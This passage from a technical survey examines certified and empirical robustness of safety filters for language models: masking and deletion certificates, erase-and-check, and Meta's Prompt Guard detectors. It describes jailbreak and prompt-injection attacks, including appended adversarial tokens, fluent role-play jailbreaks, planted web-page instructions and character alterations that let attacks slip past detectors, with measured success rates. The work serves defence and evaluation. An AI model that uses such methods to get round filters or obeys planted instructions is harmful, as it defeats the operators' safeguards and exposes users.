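With seven changed words, more than half of the copies show at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote on the original cannot certify the prediction. For a single changed word, Δ is k/L, so the method must hide more than half of the text to certify anything. Hiding more words lets the method certify against more changes, but leaves the classifier less text to judge. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.

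At deployment, a filter may receive text that has already been altered, but it can still compute a certificate for that text. If the filter passes a prompt with a certificate for three words, it would also pass every text within three word replacements of that prompt. If someone made the prompt by replacing up to three words of another request, those texts include the original request, so the filter would have passed it too. The filter may still be wrong about all of these texts.

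### How firm the published certificates are

Zeng and colleagues use a condition that is easier to meet, p − βΔ > 1/2. Here β is the share of "harmful" labels among the copies of the original that show at least one of the positions to be changed. Only those labels can be lost, so the condition is correct if β is known for the positions the attacker will choose. Zeng and colleagues estimated β for random positions and found it almost equal to p. In the example, setting β equal to p lowers the share needed for three changed words from 0.776 to 0.691.

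But attackers don't choose positions at random. In a film review, copies that show the opinion words get the correct label more often than other copies, so β is higher for the words an attacker would most want to change. A proof must use the highest β over all sets of d positions, or the safe value of 1 used in the table.

With RoBERTa as the classifier, the paper reports that at least half of the texts are certified against five changed words on AG News (short news items) and two on SST2 (sentences from film reviews). These medians appear to be one too high. The certification procedure, as printed, increases d until the condition fails and then returns the failing value. Medians of four and one would fit the formula. The paper also reports a median of one word when 40% of the words are masked, although no certificate is possible in that case. A changed word is then visible in 60% of the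 copies, so with β = p the left side of the condition is at most 0.4.

### The cost in computation and accuracy

A 50-word text has 2.1 million possible copies with five visible words, so in practice p is estimated from a sample. Zeng and colleagues classified 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to calculate a lower limit for p at 95% confidence. If all 5,000 copies get that label, the lower limit is 0.9994, which is enough to certify six changed words in the example. If the sample is only 100 copies and all get that label, the limit is 0.970, which is enough to certify only five changed words. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

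A filter that needs five milliseconds for one text would need 30 seconds for 6,000 copies processed one after another. Processing them in batches shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. An operator could skip the certificate and use only the vote, which takes fewer copies, but would have no proof for the individual prompt.

How much accuracy the masking costs depends on the task:

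| Share of words masked | Accuracy on AG News | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 85.8% | not reported |

A news item about football usually contains many words that indicate sport, so a few visible words are often enough to classify it. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, which 90% masking hides in nine out of ten copies, and the classifier then does no better than guessing.

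A short harmful request is more like the film sentence. It may be harmful only because it combines an action and a target, each named by one word. When five of 50 words are visible, both words are visible in only 0.8% of copies. A long harmful answer repeats its subject many times, so it should tolerate masking better.

The vote also helped against real attacks. On AG News, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under Jin and colleagues' synonym attack from 15.8% to 55.1%. Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting votes gave 42.7%. Zeng and colleagues note that vote counts can mislead attacks that follow small changes in a score. Some of the gain may therefore come from hindering the attack's search, which a better attack could overcome.

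### Insertions and deletions

The masking proof compares two texts position by position, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds or removes a word. This excludes all universal triggers, which are added text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers such changes by deleting words instead of masking them. It deletes each word with probability q and joins the remaining words, so the resulting text doesn't show where the deletions were.

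Suppose an attacker inserts r words. With probability qʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original text. The altered text's share of "harmful" labels is therefore at least qʳp, and the decision survives if

qʳp > 1/2

With q = 0.9, a three-word trigger anywhere in the text cannot change the decision if p is above 0.686. For six inserted words, p must be above 0.941.

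If the attacker can mix insertions, deletions and replacements, the condition for a two-label filter is p − (1 − qʳ) ≥ 1/2, which has the same form as the masking condition. At q = 0.9, p must be at least 0.771 for three edits and 0.969 for six, and the condition can't hold for seven. Raising q to 0.97 would extend the limit to 22 edits, but copies of a 50-word prompt would then average only 1.5 words.

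Huang and colleagues compared their method with RanMASK, using RoBERTa in both and testing deletion or masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table gives the best setting for each dataset. "Median" is the number of word changes the certificate covers for at least half of the texts.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Masking: accuracy | Masking: median | Deletion: accuracy | Deletion: median |
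|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

Although the medians are equal, the deletion certificates are stronger, because far more texts can be reached with six edits of any kind than with six replacements. On satirical news, Huang and colleagues estimate that the deletion certificate covers up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts at the same accuracy. The deletion method was also about three times as fast.

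The median of six for both spam and unreliable news is the highest possible at a deletion rate of 90%. The evidence in these texts is spread over hundreds of words, and the classifiers lost little accuracy. Film reviews are about as long, but their median is only two, which again suggests that the task matters more than text length. Spam filters resemble safety filters more than sentiment classifiers do, but prompts are often much shorter than these emails.

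*Text-CRS* (2023) also goes beyond replacements. It adds noise to the words' vectors and shuffles the words to provide separate certificates for synonyms, reordering, insertion and deletion, each covering only one kind of change at a time. Huang and colleagues calculated that, against an attacker who may make any edit, it guarantees robustness to zero edits for any text longer than two words. That is a harder test than the one it was designed for, but attackers can combine edits freely.

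| Method | What the attacker may do | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | Replace words with listed synonyms | Any number of words | 74.2% certified accuracy on film reviews, with a small network |
| SAFER, Ye and colleagues | Replace words with listed synonyms | Any number of words | Certificates for BERT |
| RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues | Replace words with anything | A number of words | Medians of 2 to 7 words in the tests of Huang and colleagues |
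| *Text-CRS* | Use synonyms, reorder, insert or delete | One kind of change at a time | No edits of arbitrary kind in texts over two words |
| CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues | Insert, delete and replace in any mixture | A number of edits | Medians of 2 to 8 edits |

*Text-CRS* is the only method in the table that covers reordering as a separate type of change. CERT-ED also covers moving a word, but counts it as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

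### Certificates for safety detectors

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies the robustness of harmful-request detectors. The detectors were language models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, prompted to detect such requests, so the results are not about small encoders, although the same mathematics applies to them.

The team started from p, the share of noisy copies that the detector classifies as harmful, and asked how low this share could fall after d changes to the text. They considered the worst detector that would still have produced the same p, which classifies as harmful the copies that are common for the original text and rare for the altered one. Calculating its share for the altered text is a version of the knapsack problem. The solution ranks possible copies by their probability under the altered text divided by their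 probability under the original, then takes them from the lowest ratio up until their probabilities under the original add up to p. The sum of their probabilities under the altered text is the lowest possible share. No method can prove a higher minimum from p alone.

If the noise masks each token with probability q, the probability that a masked copy looks harmful is still at least p − (1 − qᵈ) after d tokens are changed, where p is the probability before the change. Chen and colleagues compared this bound with a threshold τ of 0.000046, far below one half, so the filter blocks a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 of its masked copies looks harmful. This low threshold makes certificates possible with only 10% of the tokens masked. At that rate, certifying against two changed tokens requires a p of at least 0.9901 and certifying against four requires 0.99995, while five cannot be certified.

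On 50 harmful requests, certificates from random replacement, a related kind of noise, covered an average of 2.02 token changes for GPT-4o and 1.54 for Llama-3-8B. With masking, the averages were 2.00 and 1.82. The calculation used a million noisy copies of each request.

These averages depend on the very low threshold, and they fell to zero when the team raised it to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.000046, a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 noisy copies of harmless prompts would block nearly every harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts, which they say does not give an independent estimate of the false positive rate. Without one, an operator can't tell how many ordinary users such a filter would block. Checking whether a prompt's score is above the threshold would also require tens of thousands of copies of that prompt.

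Even a perfect detector could not have much larger certificates on these requests. If removing K words makes a request harmless, a correct detector must change its decision after those K removals, so its certificate can cover at most K − 1 changes. Chen and colleagues judged K for each request themselves, and the average limit was 2.12.

They also tested changes confined to the end of the prompt, where many attacks add text. They left the first ten tokens of each request alone, added padding at the end and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With random replacement at a rate of 25%, the certificates for Llama-3-8B covered an average of 6.41 token replacements in that region. The proof doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to six appended tokens. Erase-and-check, which removes tokens systematically instead of at random, does give a guarantee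 against appended tokens.

### Joint certificates for text and images

Some filters have to judge text and an image together, because a harmless caption and a harmless photograph can form a hateful meme. An attacker can alter both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for the text and the image don't add up to a certificate for the pair. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies are labelled harmful and the threshold is 50%. If the permitted changes to the text can lower that share by at most 30 points, and the same is true of the image, changing either one alone can't change the decision. But changing both might lower the share to 30%, below the threshold.

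Delattre and colleagues therefore apply noise to the text and the image together and rank the noisy pairs by the ratio of each pair's likelihood after the attack to its likelihood before. This ratio is the product of the ratios for the text and the image. Because the image noise is continuous, the ranking has no ties, and computing the worst case only requires finding one cut-off value.

They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks images and text against a written safety policy. On 100 memes that the model classified as unsafe only when image and text were combined, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 changed tokens at the end of the text, close to the 3.26 that a text-only certificate covered. The certified change to the image, measured as the distance between the original and changed pixel values, was 3.76 with one changed token, compared with 3.99 when the text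 could not change.

When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone. For most such memes, the method could not guarantee that the decision would stay the same if one word changed. The team used the same low threshold as Chen and colleagues, so these figures are generous. Computing a certificate took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A quicker version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. Both are far too slow to check live traffic but could be used to audit a filter before release.

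### Why the bounds do not cover free paraphrase

All the smoothing certificates for arbitrary replacements count changed words or tokens, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the example of a chatbot that must recognise when someone asks whether it is human. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" mean the same thing in this setting, but turning one into the other takes five word edits. Changing only the last word of the first question to get "Are you a parrot?" gives it a different meaning.

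A limit of five edits would therefore include some questions that should get a different answer and exclude many that should get the same one. The excluded texts are what matter for a safety filter, because an attacker who rewrites a 30-word request from scratch may change 25 words, far more than any certificate in this section covers.

Even ordinary synonym attacks often change more words than the certificates cover. Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT replaced about nine words per news item on average, while the certificates for news items cover two to four. Some of those attacks might have succeeded with fewer changes, but the certificates don't cover the altered texts that the attack produced.

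One alternative is to define the limit in terms of the vectors that represent sentences, since paraphrases should have similar vectors. A program can then try to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every vector in a region around a sentence. Casadio and colleagues point out that most vectors in such a region do not represent any real sentence. Larger regions contain more unseen paraphrases but are harder to verify.

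Generating paraphrases of a sentence and drawing the region around their vectors gave better results, but this depends on the quality of the paraphrases. In one case, a language model rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as a question about enjoying conversation, which should have a different label. The region can also miss wordings that the generator didn't produce. The proof starts from the sentence's vector, so it doesn't establish where the encoder will place a new paraphrase. In a fine-tuned encoder filter, almost all of the computation goes into producing the vector.

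## A DistilBERT filter with a safety guarantee: erase-and-check

The smoothing certificates for harmful requests cover about two changed tokens, but attackers who add text often add many more. Zou and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to comply with up to 84% of harmful requests by appending 20 tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, which gives a guarantee against additions of this length but offers no protection against rewording. The method works with any filter, and the best results came from a fine-tuned DistilBERT.

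### The procedure and the proof

In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a request. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter classifies any of these versions as harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

Let F(P) be 1 if the filter judges the text P harmful and 0 if it doesn't, and let Eᵢ(Q) be the text Q without its last i tokens. Erase-and-check computes

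EC(Q) = max { F(E₀(Q)), F(E₁(Q)), …, F(E_d(Q)) }

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and appends a sequence α of a tokens, where a is at most d. Erasing the last a tokens of P + α leaves exactly P, so P is one of the texts the filter checks, and

EC(P + α) ≥ F(P)

The proof holds whatever tokens the attacker adds and however they were found, even if the attacker knows every weight in the filter. Averaging both sides of the inequality over a set of harmful prompts shows that erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of the padded prompts as the plain filter catches of the originals. A developer therefore only has to run the plain filter on unaltered harmful prompts to calculate certified accuracy. If the filter's answers are partly random, the same inequality holds for the probability of catching each prompt.

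The guarantee also means that if a new prompt passes, it cannot consist of a request that the filter recognises as harmful plus up to d tokens added at the end.

The proof deals with tokens, but an attacker sends text, which the system has to tokenize again. If a token spans the boundary between the request and the addition, no shortened version is exactly P, which leaves a practical gap in the guarantee. Erasing characters instead of tokens would close the gap but require more checks.

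### Why only harmful prompts need a guarantee

Most certificates cover both possible decisions, but Kumar and colleagues certify only the decision to block, because a user gains nothing by disguising a harmless prompt as a harmful one. Erase-and-check can therefore block a prompt on a single harmful verdict, without a majority.

The assumption is weaker for material an agent fetches. Someone could plant a harmful sentence in a web page to make the filter reject the whole page. A plain filter has this problem too, but erase-and-check makes it worse because one suspicious fragment is enough for it to reject the page.

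To show how much the one-sided rule helps, the team compared it with a form of randomised smoothing that takes a majority vote over the same shortened texts. With d = 20, there are 21 votes. If the attacker appends 11 tokens, 11 of the 21 versions still contain some of them, and in the worst case the filter passes all 11. The vote can therefore certify at most ten added tokens. It usually certifies fewer, because the remaining versions are the request and ever shorter pieces of it, many of which are no longer harmful. If the filter flags s versions of the original request, the longest addition that a vote can certify is at most

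min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

On 50 harmful requests, even this upper limit was much lower than erase-and-check's certified accuracy for additions of any meaningful length. Chen and colleagues' very low smoothing threshold has a similar effect to the one-sided rule.

### The number of checks

The proof also works for text added elsewhere, provided the procedure tries every possible way of removing it. If the attacker may insert one block of up to d tokens anywhere, the filter must check the prompt without each block of that length or shorter. For a received prompt of n tokens, including any the attacker added, this takes

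1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2

checks. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, the filter must check every subset of up to d erased tokens, which takes

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

checks. For a prompt of 40 tokens and d = 3, that is 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth in checks | 40 tokens, d = 3 | 40 tokens, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | O(d) | 4 | 21 |
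| In one block anywhere | O(nd) | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | O(nᵈ) | 10,701 | about 619 billion |

For k separate blocks of up to d tokens each, the number of checks grows as O((nd)ᵏ). At five milliseconds per check, the 40-token prompt would take about a tenth of a second if the filter must cover 20 adversarial tokens at the end, three seconds for a 20-token block anywhere, and 54 seconds for three scattered tokens.

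Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, but they included this mode to show that the method could handle one. The existing attacks they considered add text in a block.

### Training the filter on fragments

The team built one filter by asking Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, whether each text was harmful. They instructed it to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete, which matters because most of the texts it checks are fragments.

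For the other filter, they fine-tuned DistilBERT on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts and kept another 120 of each for testing. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and ChatGPT wrote the safe ones. They also added shortened copies of the safe training prompts, labelled safe, so that the filter would learn not to flag sentences merely for being incomplete. To match each kind of attack, they shortened the prompts by removing endings, blocks or scattered tokens.

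They did not shorten the harmful prompts, because part of a harmful request may be harmless. This left far more safe examples than harmful ones, so they repeated the harmful prompts and weighted the two classes differently in the loss.

Some harmless prompts contain a harmful one, and no training can fix this. For example, removing the last word of "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that any good filter should flag. Erase-and-check therefore blocks the harmless question, unless the filter has learned to pass the shortened request, in which case the guarantee no longer covers that request.

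### Results on harmful and safe prompts

The DistilBERT filter caught all 120 harmful test prompts, so its certified accuracy was 100%. Llama 2 caught 92% of the 520 harmful prompts. With d = 20 and text added at the end of the prompt, erase-and-check passed 98% of safe prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2. DistilBERT was up to 20 times as fast as Llama 2 in this setting, and up to 40 times as fast when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt.

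The table shows how DistilBERT handled safe prompts in the two harder modes. The team measured the times on one A100 GPU.

| Where the tokens may be | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
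| Scattered | 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster than DistilBERT's as the number of checks grew. The team tested Llama 2 only up to 12 erased tokens when the tokens formed a block, and up to three when they were scattered. They attribute DistilBERT's advantage to its training on fragments.

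For blocks, the time hardly changes between 10 and 30 erased tokens because the safe prompts were so short, averaging 14 tokens with a maximum of 30. A 14-token prompt has at most 106 versions with one block removed, however large d is. A 300-token prompt has 5,811 at d = 20, and each check also takes longer. The small loss of accuracy at d = 20 or 30 is therefore weak evidence about prompts of ordinary length.

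The test was also small, with 120 safe prompts. Erase-and-check blocked two of them (a 98.3% pass rate), which is compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%.

### Faster versions without a guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also designed three methods that skip most of the checks. They tested these methods by attacking the DistilBERT filter with white-box access, adding text to the end of harmful prompts. Adding twelve tokens reduced the plain filter's detection rate from 100% to zero.

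RandEC checks the received prompt and a random sample of its shortened versions. With d = 20 and a 30% sample (six versions), it caught over 90% of the attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each. Such a sample would include the exact original prompt only 30% of the time, so the filter must also have flagged many versions that still contained some added tokens or were missing a few original ones. RandEC blocks no more safe prompts than the full procedure, because it checks only some of the same texts.

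In each round, GreedyEC tries deleting each remaining token in turn and keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's harmful score. If that score exceeds the safe score, it blocks the prompt. The method doesn't need to know where the attacker added text. With nine rounds, it caught over 94% of attacked prompts in less than 0.06 seconds each and wrongly blocked fewer than 4% of safe prompts. Nine rounds take 325 checks for a 40-token prompt.

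GradEC replaces the search over tokens with a continuous calculation. It multiplies the vector ωᵢ of each token by a number mᵢ between 0 (erased) and 1 (kept) and adjusts these numbers to make the filter's output as harmful as possible:

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of L(f(m₁ω₁, …, mₙωₙ), harmful)

Here f is the classifier and L is the loss, which is small when f predicts "harmful". After each step, GradEC rounds every mᵢ to 0 or 1 and runs the filter on the text that remains. With 100 steps, it caught 76% of the attacked prompts, in less than 0.4 seconds each. GreedyEC was faster and more accurate in this test.

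The attack targeted only the plain filter, so these figures don't show how well the three methods would withstand an adaptive attack. The full procedure's guarantee covers every possible addition of up to d tokens, including those from an adaptive attack.

### What the guarantee depends on

A filter that flags every text has a certified accuracy of 100% but is useless, because it also flags every harmless prompt. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the filter's accuracy on unaltered prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the AdvBench result is weak evidence of that accuracy.

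Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench were nearly identical to at least one other. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Kumar and colleagues do not describe keeping near-copies together when they split the prompts into training and test sets, so many of the 120 test prompts probably had close matches among the 400 training prompts.

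The safe prompts also made the task easier, because they asked about subjects such as Marie Curie, solar energy and Halloween traditions. A classifier could separate these prompts from AdvBench's harmful ones by topic alone, without learning to distinguish a harmful question about poisons from a harmless one.

The guarantee would be much lower on harder data. If erase-and-check used Na's ModernBERT guard as its filter, set to a false positive rate of 1%, it could guarantee detecting only 44.8% of the harmful texts in Na's tests. The repeated checks would also raise the false positive rate above 1%.

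If each check had an independent chance f of flagging a harmless text, m checks would give at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.1%, this is 2.1% for 21 checks, 46% for 611 checks and almost 100% for 10,701. The real figures should be lower because the shortened versions of a prompt are very similar, so the classifier's errors on them tend to occur together. DistilBERT's results on safe prompts show that training on fragments can keep the real figures low, at least for short, simple questions.

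Raising the threshold to reduce false positives would weaken the guarantee, because it lowers the plain filter's recall. A fair test would set the threshold so that the whole procedure flags, say, 1% of realistic harmless prompts, then report the plain filter's recall on unaltered harmful prompts at that threshold. Kumar and colleagues do not report this figure.

The guarantee also requires the original request to be present in full. If an attacker rewords P as P′, the proof shows only that padding P′ will not help. If the filter misses P′ on its own, the attacker needs no padding. The team lists changes to the request itself as future work.

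### Later tests with other filters

*SoK* criticises tests of guardrails for often ignoring false alarms and how much computing guardrails need. Kumar and colleagues measured both, but their attacks were less varied and their harmless prompts less realistic than those in later studies. None of the later studies described here used the DistilBERT filter.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested erase-and-check with d = 20 and Llama Guard as the filter, using 100 distinct harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The table shows the attack success rate for four target models without a defence and with erase-and-check.

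| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another language model | 69% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 2% | 34% → 1% |
| Optimised text added at the end | 80% → 17% | 3% → 1% | 47% → 3% | 4% → 2% |
| Handwritten template | 90% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Template with added text found by random search | 89% → 24% | 90% → 25% | 93% → 8% | 78% → 10% |

Chao and colleagues tested erase-and-check with Llama Guard as the filter and considered it the most solid of the three defences in their main comparison. It stopped nearly all the rewritten prompts, which its guarantee does not cover, so Llama Guard must have recognised most of them. The tests did not include Llama Guard alone, so they don't show how much the erasing added.

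The 17% success rate on Vicuna for attacks that add text at the end is more surprising, because erase-and-check was designed to stop such attacks. It doesn't contradict the proof, since Llama Guard may have missed some of the original requests, or some additions may have been longer than 20 tokens. The attackers prepared all their prompts against undefended models, so adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

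*SecurityLingua* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 4% for erase-and-check on the same benchmark with three models. Its 12 individual results are identical to those above for Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they add little new evidence. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested eight defences, including erase-and-check, and found that none stopped every attack.

False alarms varied greatly with the choice of filter. Chao and colleagues found no substantial increase in refusals on 100 harmless requests that covered the same topics as the harmful ones. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) instead used the guarded model itself, either Llama 2 or Vicuna, as the filter and tested it on 100 harmless queries from real users of a public chatbot site. Erase-and-check caught most attacks but refused almost all of these queries, and Hu and colleagues concluded that it was impractical. Llama 2 had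 let through 97% of the ChatGPT-written prompts in the original paper, so results on such prompts are a poor guide to how often a filter will refuse harmless queries from real users.

### Fluent attacks and newer certificates

Many jailbreaks surround a request with a story or role-play instead of adding a short string. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts and six guarded models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end. The average attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, compared with 13.33% without a defence. Erasing more text did not help because the filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a prompt.

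Results for individual models varied around these averages. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 43% for the most vulnerable model but rose from zero to between 1% and 11% for three others. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model comply more often, so the increases probably come from differences between runs or errors by the automated judge. The study still provides no evidence that erasing helped against these attacks.

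In principle, erasing could uncover a request that appears word for word inside a longer story. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, and a text of that length contains 80,200 continuous stretches, including the request itself. But checking them all would give the filter many chances to raise a false alarm, and it would still fail if the harmful meaning depended on the whole story.

Newer work has looked for other guarantees. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the guarded model's answers. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) point out in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this is rarely true, and they replace the assumption with a probability estimated from attack data. Their guarantee is more realistic but depends on the attacks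 in those data, whereas the proof for erase-and-check needs no attack data.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also uses random deletion, removing parts of the user's text but keeping the system's instructions intact. It fine-tunes the language model on these incomplete texts, much as Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on fragments. *C-SafeGen* (2026) instead puts a mathematical limit on the risk that the guarded model generates harmful text.

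## Meta's Prompt Guard and other small prompt-injection detectors

Prompt Guard is a small encoder from Meta that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Unlike erase-and-check, it has no robustness guarantee, so the evidence for its robustness comes only from tests. Meta released the first version in July 2024 and a thoroughly revised one in April 2025. In Meta's tests, the revised version caught far more attacks at a low false positive rate, but Meta also narrowed the range of attacks it is meant to detect.

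### The first version and its three labels

According to its model card, Meta's first release, *Prompt Guard 86M*, is a fine-tuned mDeBERTa-v3-base, the multilingual version of DeBERTa. Its layers have 86 million parameters and its token vectors another 192 million. Meta considers it small enough to check every input to a language model, even without a GPU. Meta trained it on harmless web text and ordinary prompts, along with known injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and attacks collected while testing earlier versions.

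The detector gives each text three probabilities that add up to one: benign, injection and jailbreak. A jailbreak, in Meta's definition, explicitly tries to override the model's instructions. The "injection" label is broader and covers any instruction to a language model that seems out of place, such as a sentence on a web page telling the model to recommend a certain product. Users are entitled to give instructions, but web pages normally have no reason to, so Meta recommends a different score for each source:

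score for a user's message = p(jailbreak)

score for fetched material = p(injection) + p(jailbreak)

If the probabilities are 0.10 for benign, 0.85 for injection and 0.05 for jailbreak, the text scores 0.05 as a user's message and 0.90 as part of a web page. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would pass it as a user's message but block it in a web page.

Meta reported results on five test sets:

| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | AUROC |
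|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the training sources | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Injections from the training sources | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
| Jailbreaks from a separate English source | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| Jailbreaks translated into several languages | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Indirect injections from a separate source | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

The detector was almost perfect on new texts from the sources it was trained on. It flagged harmless texts about ten times as often on the separate English source as on jailbreak data from the training sources. It also missed more than a quarter of the indirect injections.

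Soon after Meta released Prompt Guard, a trivial formatting change was enough to get attacks past it. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered the characters in prompt injections and tested several detectors. Average miss rates ranged from 20% for a detector from ProtectAI to 88% for one from Vijil, and Prompt Guard's was 70%.

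In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta now advises developers to move to the second version of Prompt Guard. The first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, is still available, and its download counter has shown about 4.5 million.

### What Meta changed in the second version

Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". A planted sentence that merely asks the model to recommend a product therefore no longer counts as an attack. This may help explain why, in the fixed-threshold test described earlier, Prompt Guard 2 missed 69% of the indirect injections meant to take over a model's behaviour.

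Meta also changed the training loss, borrowing an idea from research on recognising unfamiliar data. Let z₀ and z₁ be the raw scores for benign and malicious. The energy of a text is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

and it becomes strongly negative when either raw score is large. Cross-entropy ignores this, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Raw scores of 8 and −2 give the same probabilities as raw scores of 2 and −8, but their energies are about −8 and −2. Meta kept the cross-entropy loss and added a penalty for large negative energies on benign prompts, which discourages the first pair of scores.

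Without the penalty, training can keep lowering the loss by raising z₀ on the harmless examples, and the encoder may learn to recognise those particular kinds of harmless text. An unfamiliar harmless text then gets a lower z₀, so it looks more malicious even though it doesn't resemble an attack. The penalty holds z₀ down, which makes the decision depend more on z₁, and so on signs of an attack. Meta describes the effect as less overfitting to the harmless training data.

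Meta's third change was to modify the tokeniser to resist attacks that exploit how text is split into tokens. Like the input normalisation used against altered spelling, this helps against some disguised attacks but not against those that use different words.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

Meta compared the two versions on a private collection of jailbreaks and harmless texts from sources it had not used for training. It also tested a smaller Prompt Guard 2, which is built on DeBERTa-xsmall and has 22 million parameters in its layers.

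| Detector | AUROC, English | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUROC, several languages | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

AUROC hardly changed between the versions, while recall at a 1% false positive rate more than quadrupled. AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates, so the range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of it. A detector that caught no attacks below a 1% false positive rate and every attack above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. The first version's recall was low because a few harmless texts scored higher than most of the attacks.

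Meta attributes the improvement to the new loss and may be right, but it also expanded the training data and simplified the labels, and the model card doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the benchmark is private.

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 as part of a larger system for protecting agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as in use at Meta. Its other two main components are AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to compare an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request, and CodeShield, which looks for security flaws in code the agent writes. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* assigns attacks that use typical jailbreak wording to Prompt Guard. Only AlignmentCheck is supposed to catch a planted instruction that reads like an ordinary step in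 the agent's task.

The team tested LlamaFirewall in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents carry out tasks such as managing a calendar or a bank account while an attacker plants instructions in the material they read. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the paper, reports that 17.6% of attacks succeeded without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. Most attacks failed even without it because the agents ignored the planted instructions or failed to carry them out. The drop in attack success therefore doesn't measure a filter's recall, which is the share of all attack texts it detects, including those that would have failed anyway.

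Meta also compared detectors on their own, with each one's threshold set so that the agents lost 3% of their utility:

| Detector | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|
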